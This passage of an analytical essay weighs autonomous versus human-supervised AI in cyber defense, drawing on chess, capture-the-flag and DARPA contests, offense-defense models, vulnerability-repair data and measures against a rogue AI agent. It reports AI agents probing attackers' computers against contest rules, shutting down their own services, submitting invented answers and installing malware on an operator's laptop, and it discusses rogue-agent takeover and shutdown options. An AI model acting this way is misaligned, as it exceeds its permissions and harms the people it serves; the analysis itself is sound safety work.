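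Disconnecting equipment that keeps people alive should generally wait for human approval as well, even though the delay may do harm. Disconnecting it because of a false alarm could kill an intensive care patient within minutes. Hospitals can reduce the need for such decisions by keeping that equipment on a separate network, which also slows an intruder down.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* gives similar advice to outside developers who use the company's models. It warns that automatic monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Changing another company's software is one such action. Schneier and his coauthors expect AI agents to write repairs for products without waiting for the manufacturer, but point out that this raises questions of correctness, compatibility and liability. A hospital's agent could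 prepare and test a repair to a scanner's software overnight, and an engineer could decide whether to install it.

The case for waiting for human approval is strongest when the action affects someone else's network. The hospital can see only its own side of the attack, and the machine that seems to be attacking may belong to another victim. The agents that attacked Hugging Face operated from a Modal customer's machine. If Hugging Face's software had struck back automatically, it might have damaged the business of that customer, who had done nothing wrong. Disabling a foreign server could also be a crime, or look like an attack by the hospital's government.

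Blocking traffic from that server is different because the hospital does this on its own equipment and can reverse it. The hospital can also automatically send the hosting company a warning with the evidence. The host can then apply its own rules, perhaps by freezing the machine for an hour while its staff investigate. The hospital gets a fast response without entering anyone else's computer.

Waiting for human approval works only if someone with the authority to decide is available. The agents first took private files from Hugging Face at about 04:40 UTC on a Saturday. A hospital that reserves its most serious decisions for people needs someone on call at that hour, and a backup in case that person doesn't answer.

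## Do people add anything when paired with machines against machines?

Keeping someone on call at night makes sense only if that person improves on what the software would do alone. Competitions offer some of the best evidence on this, because the entrants face much the same task and are scored on it. The results suggest that people now add little by choosing a machine's individual moves, and sometimes hinder it. People still help when a machine gets stuck on a failure it hasn't encountered before. Competitions provide much less evidence about how well people set goals and limits, because the organizers set most of them for everyone.

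During a cyberattack on a hospital, people choosing moves might decide which laptop to isolate next. People setting goals and limits decide before the attack that medication records matter more than email, and that no software may disconnect a ventilator. People repairing an unfamiliar failure might notice that the defensive software has stopped because its disk is full, and clear some space.

### Chess with any help allowed

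In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like, including chess programs. The Playchess server hosted a freestyle tournament in June 2005 with a first prize of $10,000. The entrants included two Hydra machines, which ran on special chess hardware, and grandmasters working with computers. Neither Hydra reached the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). With four players left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

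Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, then won the tournament with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against a grandmaster who had a strong colleague and computers of his own. Some of the grandmasters in the tournament had ratings about 1,000 points higher than theirs. Under the standard rating formula, a player that far behind should score 1/(1 + 10^(1000/400)) points per game, or about one point in 300 games, so ordinary chess skill didn't decide the result.

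The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). In the final, each side had 60 minutes for a game plus 15 seconds per move. They usually picked up to three candidate moves, split the analysis between them and compared different engines' evaluations. They had prepared their openings thoroughly and knew which kinds of position each engine evaluated poorly. In the decisive game, nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first, but they moved their queen instead to hinder their opponent's only sensible plan. But in an earlier match, they chose badly in a complicated position and came close to losing.

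People still had an edge two years later, though a smaller one. Mission Control, a 32-processor machine playing alone, came first among 112 entrants in the main event of the sixth tournament (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). But it finished behind several teams of people with computers in the final, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. The winning team's leader had written one of the best engines. An organizer's report on ChessBase says that tie-break games with much less thinking time had given engines playing alone an advantage.

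People contributed less as engines improved because the engines made fewer mistakes for them to correct. Suppose a player overrules the engine five times in a game. If the player is right three times, the team is one move better off. With a stronger engine, the player might be right only once, leaving the team three moves worse off. A sensible player would then stop overruling the engine and add nothing except perhaps some opening preparation.

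Correspondence chess should give people their best chance to improve on machines, since players may use engines and have days to think about each move. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* is by a player who won a North American tournament in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, when commercial engines were too weak to affect play much. Today the great majority of top-level games end in draws, so it is hard to tell whether people still add anything, because even a player with better ideas than the engine can rarely beat an opponent with the same engine.

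Chess isn't a very good guide to security, and it could either understate or overstate what people add. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change and everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so an engine can improve by playing itself millions of times. A hospital's defenders can't see the intruder, may not have a complete list of their own machines, and could face an attacker who telephones the front desk. These complications probably leave more for people to do. But chess players start with equal forces and get an hour for a game, and a hospital may have neither advantage. The draws are also less discouraging than they look, because a hospital only needs to avoid losing.

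### Solving puzzles against the clock

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams solve security puzzles, such as breaking a cipher or hacking into a deliberately insecure website. Each solution reveals a hidden piece of text, the "flag", which earns points.

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, compared agents working alone with people assisted by AI. They held a 24-hour contest on a university campus with 17 new puzzles and 95 participants, 41 of whom joined the study and could use an AI assistant. They also ran four agent programs on the same puzzles, each with three different models. The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It cost $96 in model fees and needed about a fifth of the human teams' total running time.

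Most of the people were students, and 17 of the 41 had never entered such a contest, so experts might have done better. Tang and colleagues found that teams often fell behind because people gave the model vague instructions or left out information it needed, not because the model reasoned poorly. An agent, by contrast, wrote its own instructions and chose its own tools. Many teams had planned to work alongside the assistant but ended up handing it entire puzzles. People who knew more about security wrote more detailed requests and got better answers.

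In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box ran a larger contest, with 36 puzzles for 120 teams that used AI and 958 that didn't. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, reports that the teams with AI solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of the others, but at only 1.7 times the rate among the top 5%. Some of the weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower, and they could lose time following an agent into repetitive dead ends. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, the only team to solve all 36 puzzles was human, and the best AI team solved 32. These comparisons aren't a proper experiment, because the teams that used AI may have differed from the others in skill or preparation.

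Results for AI entrants vary widely with the puzzles and the date. The results in the table come from Shapira and from Anthropic, which entered Claude in seven contests during 2025.

| Contest | Puzzles | AI result |
|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | 20, mostly codes and program analysis | Best agent 20th of 403 registered teams |
| Cyber Apocalypse, 2025 | 62, on a wide range of subjects | Best agent solved 20 and came 859th; 8,129 human teams registered |
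| DEF CON qualifier, April 2025 | Expert level | Claude solved none |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies, June 2025 | 30 | Claude was fourth after an hour and 39th after three days |
| BSidesSF, 2026 | 52 | A system running several models solved all of them and came first of 688 teams |

People contributed to all of these results by building the agents before the contest began. The Decoder reports that one team in the AI vs. Humans contest spent about 500 hours on its system and another spent 17 hours adjusting existing systems. The first came 20th and the second 33rd, so most of the performance seems to have come from the underlying models. Tang and colleagues' best agent also depended heavily on its model, and its score fell from 4,900 to 1,100 when they gave it an older, weaker one.

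Puzzle contests may soon be as hard to interpret as correspondence chess. At BSidesSF, 16 teams reached the maximum score, and the AI system placed first only on a tie-break. Some organizers now forbid AI. EPFL, the Swiss university that hosts LakeCTF, says the contest's strict ban on AI set it apart from many similar events.

All this is fairly strong evidence against having a person choose each step of a technical task that software can check for itself. It counts against advisory AI much more than against task-limited agents.

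### Contests in which nobody could step in

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has twice held contests in which people couldn't intervene after the start. In the Cyber Grand Challenge of August 2016, seven systems spent nearly ten hours attacking one another's software and repairing their own. The software was new to every system and ran on a simplified operating system built for research. A system lost points if its repairs broke the service it was protecting, so it couldn't win by switching everything off.

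The winner, Mayhem, took the lead in round 10 of 95 and kept it, even though a system failure caused it to score zero in several later rounds, according to *Carnegie Mellon team wins AI security battle royale*. Mayhem then played against human teams in the DEF CON hacking contest and finished last. That was a decade ago, before language models could write programs, so the result is weak evidence of how today's agents would do.

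DARPA scored the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven systems, selected from 42 entrants, used language models to search real open-source software for flaws the organizers had planted, and tried to repair them. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them.

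Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average repair took 45 minutes. DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be any scoring success, including proving that a flaw exists or correctly judging somebody else's report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them repaired. Much of that money paid for several teams to do the same work, so a single system would probably be cheaper.

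The final score depended heavily on which systems kept running. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, had 219.4. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the gap to stability. The second- and third-placed systems were competitive early but stopped gaining many points partway through, probably because one large program needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. A different team ranked second at proving that flaws existed, but a fault in how its system submitted results lost it most of its points for repairs. Even the winner's system failed on every challenge from one project, and no one noticed at the time.

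An engineer could probably have freed disk space or restarted the scheduler within an hour, with at least three of the contest's seven phases still to come. No team was allowed an engineer, so the contest didn't test this. Better software could also have prevented these failures. A simple program can delete old files when a disk is nearly full if someone anticipated the problem, but people are more useful for failures that nobody anticipated.

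Tang and colleagues tested this more directly. After their contest, they asked the best agent's developers to return to the five puzzles it had failed and give it occasional help. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700, enough to have won the contest. One of these puzzles involved a program that opens a window on the screen, but the agent's test machine had no screen, and the agent used up its whole budget trying to run the program. A person told it to read the program's code instead, gave it a file that a firewall had blocked and suggested looking at more of the code. The agent then solved the puzzle without further help.

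This result supports having a person available, but the comparison somewhat overstates how much the person helped, because the agent got extra time as well as hints and the helpers were its own developers. Even with this help, three of the five puzzles remained unsolved.

Some of the failures would be easy for almost anyone to fix. In one of Anthropic's 2025 contests, a server greeted every visitor with an animated aquarium drawn in text characters. Whenever Claude tried to log in, pictures of fish filled the limited amount of text it could keep in view. Software then summarized the session for a fresh copy of Claude, which no longer knew that it had been trying to log in, and Claude never got into the server. Developers have surely fixed this problem by now, but attackers have good reason to look for other things that confuse a model but not a person.

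### Defending a live network

The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition resembles real defense more closely than a puzzle does. Each student team takes over a vulnerable network and has to keep its services running while professional hackers attack it and organizers send business tasks to complete. In the two-day national final of April 2026, ten teams of eight students competed against a team of up to 32 Claude agents, which worked with little help from Anthropic's staff. The agents came seventh of 11, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a respectable result given that all ten student teams had won their regional contests.

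In *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, qweary (2026), a member of the attacking side, describes one reason people might have done better. The attackers planted the same unfamiliar malicious program in every team's network. One student team found and removed it before the attackers activated it, and was the only team still running afterwards. Other teams removed it later. The team that found it early finished sixth, just ahead of the agents. This single case doesn't prove that people are better at noticing unfamiliar threats, especially since the other nine student teams also missed the program before it was activated.

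The western regional contest in March had a similar result, with 30 to 40 Claude agents finishing fifth of nine. They kept fewer services running than most of the student teams. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026) estimates that they also answered more business tasks than all the other teams combined. But the judges rejected over half of their answers as nonsensical, invented or incomplete. A person checking the answers before the agents sent them might have raised the score considerably, even if far fewer were sent.

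The agents also began probing the attackers' own computers, which the rules forbid, and the organizers had to intervene. After the attackers sent a message hinting that some of the agents' files weren't really theirs, the agents started shutting down their own services to remove the supposed intruders. They took a significant amount of time to correct this. In a hospital, that mistake could do more harm than the attack. Requiring the software to ask a person before stopping more than one important service would have contained the mistake, but it would also slow the response to a real infection.

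The placings are only rough comparisons. The agents didn't have to defend the cameras, printers and industrial controls that the students did, because those needed physical connections. In the national final, different teams faced different attackers. Anthropic also gave each student team at the western regional $100 worth of Claude, so that contest compared AI alone with people who had some AI. The models have also improved since April. If the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, it has roughly quadrupled since then, and a team of agents might now win.

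On the attacking side, people and agents worked together. qweary, who used to report five to ten successful attacks per contest, reported more than 30 on the first day of the regional while working with a group of agents. NECCDC's *Regionals Debrief* (2026), the organizers' slides for the northeast regional, named Claude the attackers' most valuable player. Two of the attackers in the national final sometimes left their agents running while they went out for lunch, and during one lunch an agent used a default password to break into a machine. But they gave the agents particular tasks and watched for serious mistakes. These precautions were wise, since The Star reports that another attacker's agent installed malicious software on his own laptop to study it.

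So these exercises nearly reverse the situation that worries critics of tool AI, because experts directed the attacking agents while a team of agents defended with little direction. A direct test would have people with bounded tools defend a network against agents that nobody was directing. Supervision may have made the attacking agents more effective, in which case defenders might find undirected agents easier to stop, but it may also have slowed the agents down.

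The organizers also made the hardest decisions for everyone by assigning points to each service and task. In a hospital, which has no assigned points, disconnecting the pharmacy system might stop an intruder but delay medication for 40 patients. Someone would have to decide which matters more, and winning every puzzle contest would give a model no special authority to do so. Contests could test how well such decisions are made by leaving the goals vague and asking doctors and patients to judge the results, but these didn't.

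People who mostly supervise software may also lose the skills they need to repair it. According to qweary, the student attackers who worked by hand at the western regional probably learned more than those who used agents, even though they achieved much less. An experienced hacker can tell an agent to stop running a program and read its code instead, having been stuck the same way before. A hospital that lets software handle every routine intrusion should therefore have its staff practice on some by hand, preferably on a copy of the network where being slow does no harm.

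## Does better AI help attackers or defenders more?

Better AI probably helps attackers first and defenders later, but defenders gain only if they repair most of the flaws they find. In 2026, AI has been finding software flaws much faster than people can repair them. A more autonomous flaw finder wouldn't change this, because most of the delay comes after someone finds the flaw.

### When more spending helps each side

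The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. If an invader has to spend $3 million to defeat an army that cost $1 million, the balance favors the defender. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. If a country can afford a wall along only half its border, an invader can go around it. If both countries double their budgets, the wall covers the whole border and the invader may be unable to get in, even with an army twice the size.

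Garfinkel and Dafoe expect several kinds of conflict to follow this pattern. Growing investment favors the attacker while the defense still has gaps, and favors the defender once it has filled most of them. Their main example for computer security is the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has *V* flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find a fraction *x* of them at random. The attacker knows about *V*·*x* flaws, and the defender has missed a fraction 1 − *x* of those, so the number that the attacker can exploit is

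*V*·*x*·(1 − *x*)

Better AI helps both sides find a larger share of the flaws. If there are 100 flaws, the attacker can exploit 9 when each side finds 10, 25 when each finds 50, and 9 again when each finds 90.

This assumes the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If it repairs only a fraction *f* of them, the number becomes *V*·*x*·(1 − *f*·*x*).

| Share of 100 flaws that each side finds | Exploitable if the defender repairs all it finds | If it repairs 80% | If it repairs half |
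|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 50 |

The number falls only once *x* passes 1/(2*f*). If defenders repair half or less of what they find, *x* never passes that point, and better flaw finding helps attackers however much it improves.

The model may overestimate how many flaws only the attacker finds, because it assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both sides use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show helps the defender. Suppose each side finds 50 of the 100 flaws, and 40 of those are the same. Then the defender has missed only 10 of the flaws the attacker found, instead of the 25 expected by chance.

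But the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that AI coding tools are increasing "security debt", the backlog of unresolved weaknesses. Dontje's *There's only so much code* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that most flaws found this year are in old code, so discoveries should eventually decline if developers clear that backlog and use AI to check new code before releasing it.

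In the mathematical model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the defender can start with the advantage and then lose it, because each increase in the defender's AI investment also raises the return on the attacker's AI investment.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

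Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) reports on a public dashboard that its models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Openwall (2026), which hosts a software security mailing list, preserves the dashboard's figures from May, so we can see how repairs have progressed.

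| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share repaired doubled, but the number still waiting roughly tripled. If 12% were the final figure, 88 of every 100 flaws would remain open to attack even if both sides found every flaw. The final figure should be higher, since many reports are recent and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) expressed suspicion about the low number of repairs in the May figures and criticized Anthropic for withholding details.

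In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes receiving a flood of these reports as the maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and few come with a fix. Once he and his colleagues confirm a flaw, they can usually fix it quickly. He also quotes a security company's account of an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, the review alone, before any fixes, cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

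Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. GitHub and Microsoft tried checking findings before passing them on. According to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), thousands of raw findings became 99 reports for six projects.

This suggests that defenders should now spend more on repair than on discovery. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the two as separate purchases. While attacks continue, its formulas imply an expected loss of

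(*L*/*μ*)·(1 − √(*m*·*μ*/*θ*))

where *m* is the rate of discovery, *μ* is the rate of repair, and *L* and *θ* are constants. If repairs become half as fast, a small improvement in discovery is worth about 41% more than before, but a small improvement in repair is worth over four times as much. The exact numbers depend on the model, but it makes sense that speeding up repair is worth most when repair is slow.

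An autonomous defender could try to do the whole job, from finding a flaw to installing the repair, but one problem is the quality of its repairs. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), an interview with one of the researchers who tested AI-written repairs, reports that about half were ineffective. The systems in DARPA's contest did better and repaired about 80% of the planted flaws they found, though they didn't have to persuade a volunteer maintainer to accept a repair or a hospital to install it.

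Defenders also need permission to install fixes, and making their AI more autonomous doesn't give them that permission. Maintainers decide what goes into their software, and hospitals decide what runs on their machines. Companies that own their code have less trouble, which is largely why Anthropic's business customers could patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used a bounded tool, running on a Claude model, that scans code and proposes fixes.

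### Repairs that nobody has installed

A fix doesn't protect users until they install it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that developers have fixed in a project's main code but not in a released version. These flaws used to be hard to find and are now easy to find, presumably for attackers too.

Publishing a repair can also show attackers where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn these clues into working attacks, which leaves users less time to update. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites figures from the security company Rapid7 showing that, from July to September, attackers began using serious flaws an average of three days after the flaws became public. A hospital that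 installs updates once a month would have about a 77% chance of taking more than a week to repair a flaw made public on a random day.

So far, though, attacks have grown much more slowly than discoveries of flaws. Rosendahl (2026) found in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* that the number of published flaws rose 105% in a year, while the number on an official list of flaws that attackers have used rose 37%, up from 30% the year before. Microsoft published 975 flaws in September, and Dontje reports that attackers used only three of them. Just 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked involved operational use of AI.

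This is good evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but weaker evidence against one next year. The list includes only attacks somebody has noticed, and spies often go unnoticed for months. Attackers may also have had little need for new flaws, since a third of the flaws on the list date from 2025 or earlier. A hospital that hasn't installed last year's updates is vulnerable whether or not anyone uses AI.

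Attackers use only a few of the flaws that are discovered, which also gives defenders an opportunity. If a hospital could predict which three of Microsoft's 975 flaws attackers would use, it could repair those at once and test the other updates properly. Advisory AI is suited to making that prediction.

Rushing every repair can also do harm. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies in one week of November, and that rushed repairs may be to blame. It also reports disagreement about how long the flood of vulnerabilities will last. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux operating system, sees signs that it has peaked, while Anthropic's deputy security chief expects a "vulnerability tsunami" within months.

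### Eighteen advantages in computer security

The balance between attackers and defenders depends on more than flaws. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that computer security favors defenders and nine that it favors attackers, then considered how better AI might affect each. He concludes that no single answer covers them all, and calls his assessments preliminary. The table summarizes his arguments. The last column is an inference from them and from the evidence on automatic responses, not Lohn's own view.

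| Advantage | Possible effect of better AI | Would a more autonomous defender change it? |
|---|---|---|
| **For defenders** | | |
| They design their own networks | Small organizations could get expert help | Little, since advice and prepared settings do most of the work |
| They can limit the damage in advance, as with backups | AI could spot overlooked risks, but staff may lose manual skills | No |
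| They can watch everything on their networks | AI can read far more records, but attackers can deceive it | Somewhat, if nobody is on duty to investigate |
| They can install as much computing power as they can afford | They can run larger models there than an intruder can | No |
| Attackers must get through every layer | Both sides get faster | Somewhat, against unfamiliar attacks |
| They outnumber attackers and share discoveries | The number of agents grows on both sides | No |
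| Attacks take time to prepare | Preparation gets shorter | Somewhat, by responding sooner |
| Attackers risk retaliation | More reliable AI could make them bolder | No |
| Attackers usually act illegally | Little direct effect | No |
| **For attackers** | | |
| They need only one success | They can make more attempts | No |
| They choose the victim | There may be more targets, but fewer easy ones | Only for victims who install it |
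| They choose the moment | Both sides react faster to news of a flaw | Little, since simpler software is also always on |
| They choose the goal | Agents could decide once they are inside | Little |
| Targets are easy to find | More attacks give defenders more chances to trace attackers | Little |
| Defenders' systems must keep working | AI could test updates | No, and its mistakes could add to the problem |
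| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Faster progress favors attackers | Yes, if the owner gives it authority |
| Defenders repeat the same weaknesses | AI-written code could spread one mistake widely | No, because identical agents share weaknesses |
| Defenders depend on shared components | Systems get more complex, but AI could map them | No |

Bureaucracy is the only factor that more autonomy would clearly change, and even there people have an alternative. Lohn suggests that organizations delegate some tactical decisions and approve new versions of a trusted product in advance. They could also prepare stricter network settings for an emergency, which would take effect as quickly on a person's order as on an AI's. An agent could adapt better than a prepared plan, but Lohn thinks it may be unwise to delegate some actions, such as wiping a computer.

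### Mistakes, early access and neglected targets

Attackers can tolerate more mistakes than defenders, and this matters most when a defender needs several repairs to work. Suppose AI-written attacks and repairs each work half the time, independently of one another. An attacker who tries ten attacks has a 99.9% chance that at least one works. A defender who needs ten repairs to work has about a 0.1% chance that all of them do. The defender can test each repair first, but that takes time. An autonomous defender would need to make far fewer mistakes than an autonomous attacker to do equally well, and that would be harder without human review.

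Defenders have a better chance if they get new AI first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations would join the project's first 50. Suppose early access lets defenders find 90 of 100 flaws while attackers can find only 10. If defenders repair half of what they find, attackers can exploit 5.5 flaws on average. Once attackers catch up and also find 90, they can exploit 49.5. If defenders had used the delay to repair 90% of what they found, attackers could exploit only about 17. The head start therefore helps mainly by giving defenders time for repairs, and they don't need an autonomous agent to use it.

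Defenders also know their own systems, at least in principle. A hospital can give its AI complete records and let it scan every program, while an intruder who tried that might set off an alarm. This advantage is smaller for open-source software, because attackers can study the same code on their own computers. Lohn also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in understanding specialized equipment, because defenders usually understand it already. But some defenders know their systems less well than they think. Lohn quotes a former head of the US National Security Agency's hacking team, who said his staff got to know networks better than the people who designed them. A task-limited agent could help by keeping an accurate list of a hospital's machines.

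Defensive AI doesn't help organizations that don't use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument that the advantage later shifts to defenders assumes companies invest in defense. Suppose 95% of a country's 6,000 hospitals install an urgent security fix within three days. An attacker targeting one particular hospital then has only a 5% chance of finding it exposed, but one willing to attack any hospital still has 300 to choose from.

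An autonomous defender could help a small hospital with no security staff, but the hospital would have to buy it, trust it and give it access. Automatic updates require less of the hospital and would close many of the same security gaps. Whether hospitals that neglect security adopt either one depends more on money and regulation than on how autonomous the software is.

### Biology and other domains

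Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern doesn't hold everywhere. They think it may apply to defense against drone swarms, but probably not to missile defense. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that the United States invested heavily during the Cold War in a system to intercept nuclear missiles but never made it impermeable. It also argues that attackers have the advantage in biology and in essential infrastructure such as power and water.

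Biology is probably the worst case for defenders, because a pathogen spreads while they make a countermeasure. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections and doubles every five days. If scientists need 10 days to design a vaccine and 60 days to produce and distribute it, there will be about 1.6 million infections by then. If AI designs the vaccine in an hour, there will be about 410,000. That would be a large benefit, but production and distribution would still take 60 days, and an AI that acted without human approval would still need factories, trials and people to give the injections.

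Sometimes no countermeasure exists. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology currently favors offense and that AI may increase that advantage.

These judgments may overstate how much technology determines the balance. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no fixed balance between offense and defense, and that their effects depend largely on strategy and politics. For example, a purely defensive missile shield can be destabilizing. The essay accepts that AI and especially biology are partial exceptions, where some defensive technology is very promising. Politics also matters less against a rogue agent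 that nobody can deter.

Prevention looks more promising than a cure. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, proposes that DNA synthesis companies use AI to compare every order with known pathogens and stop production when it finds something dangerous. He describes defensive AI as autonomous, but this program would need permission only to stop production, so it could be a pre-authorized response.

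Screening would still depend on computer security. An attacker who used a single unrepaired software flaw to break into the DNA company and switch off the screening program could undo the biological defense too. A defeat in one domain can therefore cause a defeat in another, which makes the "single domain theorem", the claim that one decisive defeat is enough for a takeover, more worrying. An autonomous defender on the company's network might notice the intruder, but a simple rule that stops the DNA machines whenever the screening program isn't running might also prevent the attacker from making unscreened DNA.

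## Must defenders stop a rogue agent, or can they withstand it?

If a DNA company's machines stop whenever its screening program fails, the company can protect people without finding the rogue agent attacking it. The agent can then try another company. Defenders can probably tolerate this if no single success would be disastrous and they repair weaknesses faster than the agent finds new ones. Otherwise, they have to stop the agent. Bounded tools can do a lot to help people withstand an agent, but tracking one down across other people's computers requires software with much more freedom to act.

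### Shutting everything down

Stopping an agent (interdiction) is hardest when its copies are running all over the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), of the American research organization RAND, examines some desperate measures for that case. He assumes the agent threatens the survival of humanity or the US government, and considers only measures the United States could take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect.

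The most violent measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces sudden high voltages in wires. At its strongest, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna, enough to destroy small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse's field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centers may be well shielded. The field is also strong only over about 100,000 square kilometers beneath each explosion, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The pulses might damage power grids more than the agent, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer doubts that this option is viable.

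Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but nobody can do it from one place. The easiest target may be the system that translates website names into the numeric addresses computers use. Twelve organizations run its central servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an agent could use the numeric addresses directly. Crews could also disconnect the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks meet, along with groups of undersea cables. That would probably disrupt most traffic but leave satellites and private cables working. The agent would keep running on every machine it had reached, and people would have to organize its removal without the internet.

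Neither measure requires any AI. They do so much damage because they can't be limited to the agent's computers. A shutdown would be much less harmful in a country whose hospitals and power companies could work offline for a week, so a government that wants this option should invest in that resilience first.

### Programs that hunt other programs

Vermeer considers AI tools, meaning narrow models with little or no agency, more likely to work than the other measures, though still highly speculative. One proposal is "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the agent needs. They would have to break into systems and rewrite themselves as the agent adapted. Vermeer would like them to have a kill switch but treats it as optional, partly because the agent might find and use it.

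Digital vermin might not need to be very intelligent, but they aren't bounded in any useful sense, because they spread without a fixed limit, change themselves and may have no off switch. If they reached a hospital, they could make its computers unusable whether or not a rogue agent was there.

A "hunter-killer" program would instead look for copies of the agent and delete them. It is closer to a bounded tool because its task has an end. But nobody could be sure when the last copy was gone, and until then the hunter would be breaking into strangers' computers and changing its methods. Vermeer suspects that a hunter can't be both effective and under human control, since a hunter with less independence than its opponent might lose. But he also points out that the hunter could use whole data centers, while the agent would have to steal computing power. That advantage might make up for some limits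 on what the hunter is allowed to do.

Welchia, a worm released in 2003, was a crude version of this. It entered computers through the same flaw as another worm, Blaster, then deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia had a narrow job and a date for deleting itself, but those limits didn't make it safe. It had no limit on traffic, so its search for more machines disrupted networks, and none of the computers' owners had agreed to run it.

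A more acceptable hunter would run only where owners allow it. Microsoft already sends Windows users a program that removes common malicious software. A government could ask software companies to distribute something similar that looks for one identified agent, deletes it and expires after a week. That would be a bounded tool by most definitions. But it would miss copies that had rewritten themselves beyond recognition, and an agent that controlled its own server would refuse the update. To reach those copies, the hunter would need the ability to adapt and permission to break in, and it would then no longer be bounded.

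### What officials wanted in an exercise

Someone would have to order any of these measures, perhaps before knowing who or what was attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played the US president's senior national security advisers.

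The story begins after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

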